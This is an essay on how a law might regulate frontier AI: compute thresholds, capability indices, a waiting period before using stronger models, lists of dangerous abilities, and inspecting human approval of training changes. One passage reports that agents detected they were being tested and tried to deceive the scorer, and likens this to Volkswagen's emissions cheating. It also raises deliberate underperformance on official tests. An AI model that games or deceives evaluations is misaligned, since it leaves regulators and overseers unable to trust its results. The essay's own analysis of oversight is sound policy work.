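An outside estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* put that improvement at about sixfold a year. At this rate, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations to train today could be matched with 1.7 × 10²⁵ a year from now and 2.8 × 10²⁴ a year after that, which is below even the EU's threshold. That threshold still covers older models such as GPT-4, which is far weaker than today's models but took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, according to Epoch AI's estimate.

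How much this matters depends on the legal consequences of crossing the threshold. If duties apply only to individual models above 10²⁶ operations, most of the 2026 Claude models are exempt. If one such model brings the whole company under the law, as with some duties in SB 53, the company gains little by keeping its other models small. The EU only presumes that a model above its compute threshold is dangerous. The developer can argue that the model is harmless, and the Commission can designate a dangerous model that used less computation. Because computation is a rough proxy, it is a better basis for a presumption that can be corrected than for a criminal ban.

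Kaplan proposes measuring the models' capabilities instead. This is closer to what a regulator wants to know, but it has problems that counting computation avoids. Capabilities can be scored only after training, the indices have no natural zero, and the companies run many of the tests. A regulator could use both measures, choosing which models must be tested by their computation and which rules apply by the test results. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so a regulator might also learn more from a company's total computing power than from the amount used in any one training run.

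### Amodei's waiting period

Dario Amodei's proposals show how much can depend on a measure of capability. In "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" (November 2026), he outlined a law with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and a government power to block risky training. He opposes a general pause, but wants developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

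The days are easy to count, but the law would also have to define "much stronger". If it meant a score 10% higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the size of that gain would depend on where Epoch had put the index's two fixed points. The law would therefore have to specify the gain in index points rather than as a percentage.

If the limit were 10 points, a company could build a series of models that each gained 9 points over the one before and never have to wait. For small gains to add up, each new model would have to be compared with the last one that had been through the wait. At the recent frontier pace of about 14 points a year, a company would then reach the limit every eight or nine months.

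The wait might also slow research less than it seems to, because the company could keep using the older model. Suppose research would go 1.2 times as fast with the new model as with the old one. Work that takes 75 days with the old model would then take 62.5 with the new one, so a 75-day wait would delay research by 12.5 days. The benefit of the wait would come mainly from what testers did during it, and the law should probably specify what they have to find out before it ends.

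According to Axios's "AI leaders beg" (December 2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", which means an industry's control of the rules that are supposed to restrain it. Compulsory assessments do cost a small company proportionally more than a large one, but the waiting period applies to the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic. The charge would be most convincing if the companies also chose how capability is measured. Anthropic keeps its own version of the capability index and blacked out most of the evidence METR found most informative, so a law that relied on such figures would leave the regulator dependent on the company it regulates.

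### Dangerous abilities and the closed loop

A law can restrict AI without defining intelligence. Governments regulate explosives by what they do and who may have them, and a law could similarly list dangerous AI abilities. Such a list is easier to apply than either half of the Sanders–Casar definition, because testers can examine each ability separately.

The bill's list is inadequate because it names abilities without specifying how skilled a model must be. "Hacking into computers" covers a model that guesses the password "1234" as well as one that defeats a hardened network. A usable rule might apply to any model that takes over a specified kind of network, unaided, in more than half of 20 attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol would probably count as safe under that rule and GPT-6.2 Astra would not, and lawyers could do little to dispute either result.

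Developers could still design a model to do badly on the official test. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect an emissions test and run cleanly only while it lasted. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. An AI model might do this without anyone telling it to, since the July agents detected that they were in a test and tried to deceive the scorer. Inspectors would therefore need to see a model's ordinary work as well as its test results.

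A list of abilities also leaves out any that its drafters did not foresee. American drug law had this problem when chemists made slightly altered versions of banned drugs. In 1986 Congress extended the law to substances "substantially similar" to listed ones, which closed the gap but made the law vaguer. A general definition of superintelligence could serve as a similar catch-all, but it seems too vague to support a 20-year sentence. It would be safer to let an agency add abilities to the list as testers find them, with public notice.

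Narayanan thinks regulators should focus on preventing a closed loop, in which AI builds better AI without people, because it is a more tractable target than computation, superintelligence or thresholds of harm. In his view, people remain in control as long as they can oversee the work at enough points, even if AI does most of the tasks. An inspector could look for this oversight in a company's records by checking who approved the last ten changes to a training run, how long they took, and whether they ever refused a change. If one employee approves 400 changes in an afternoon, the company has closed the loop, regardless of how its models score on an intelligence test.
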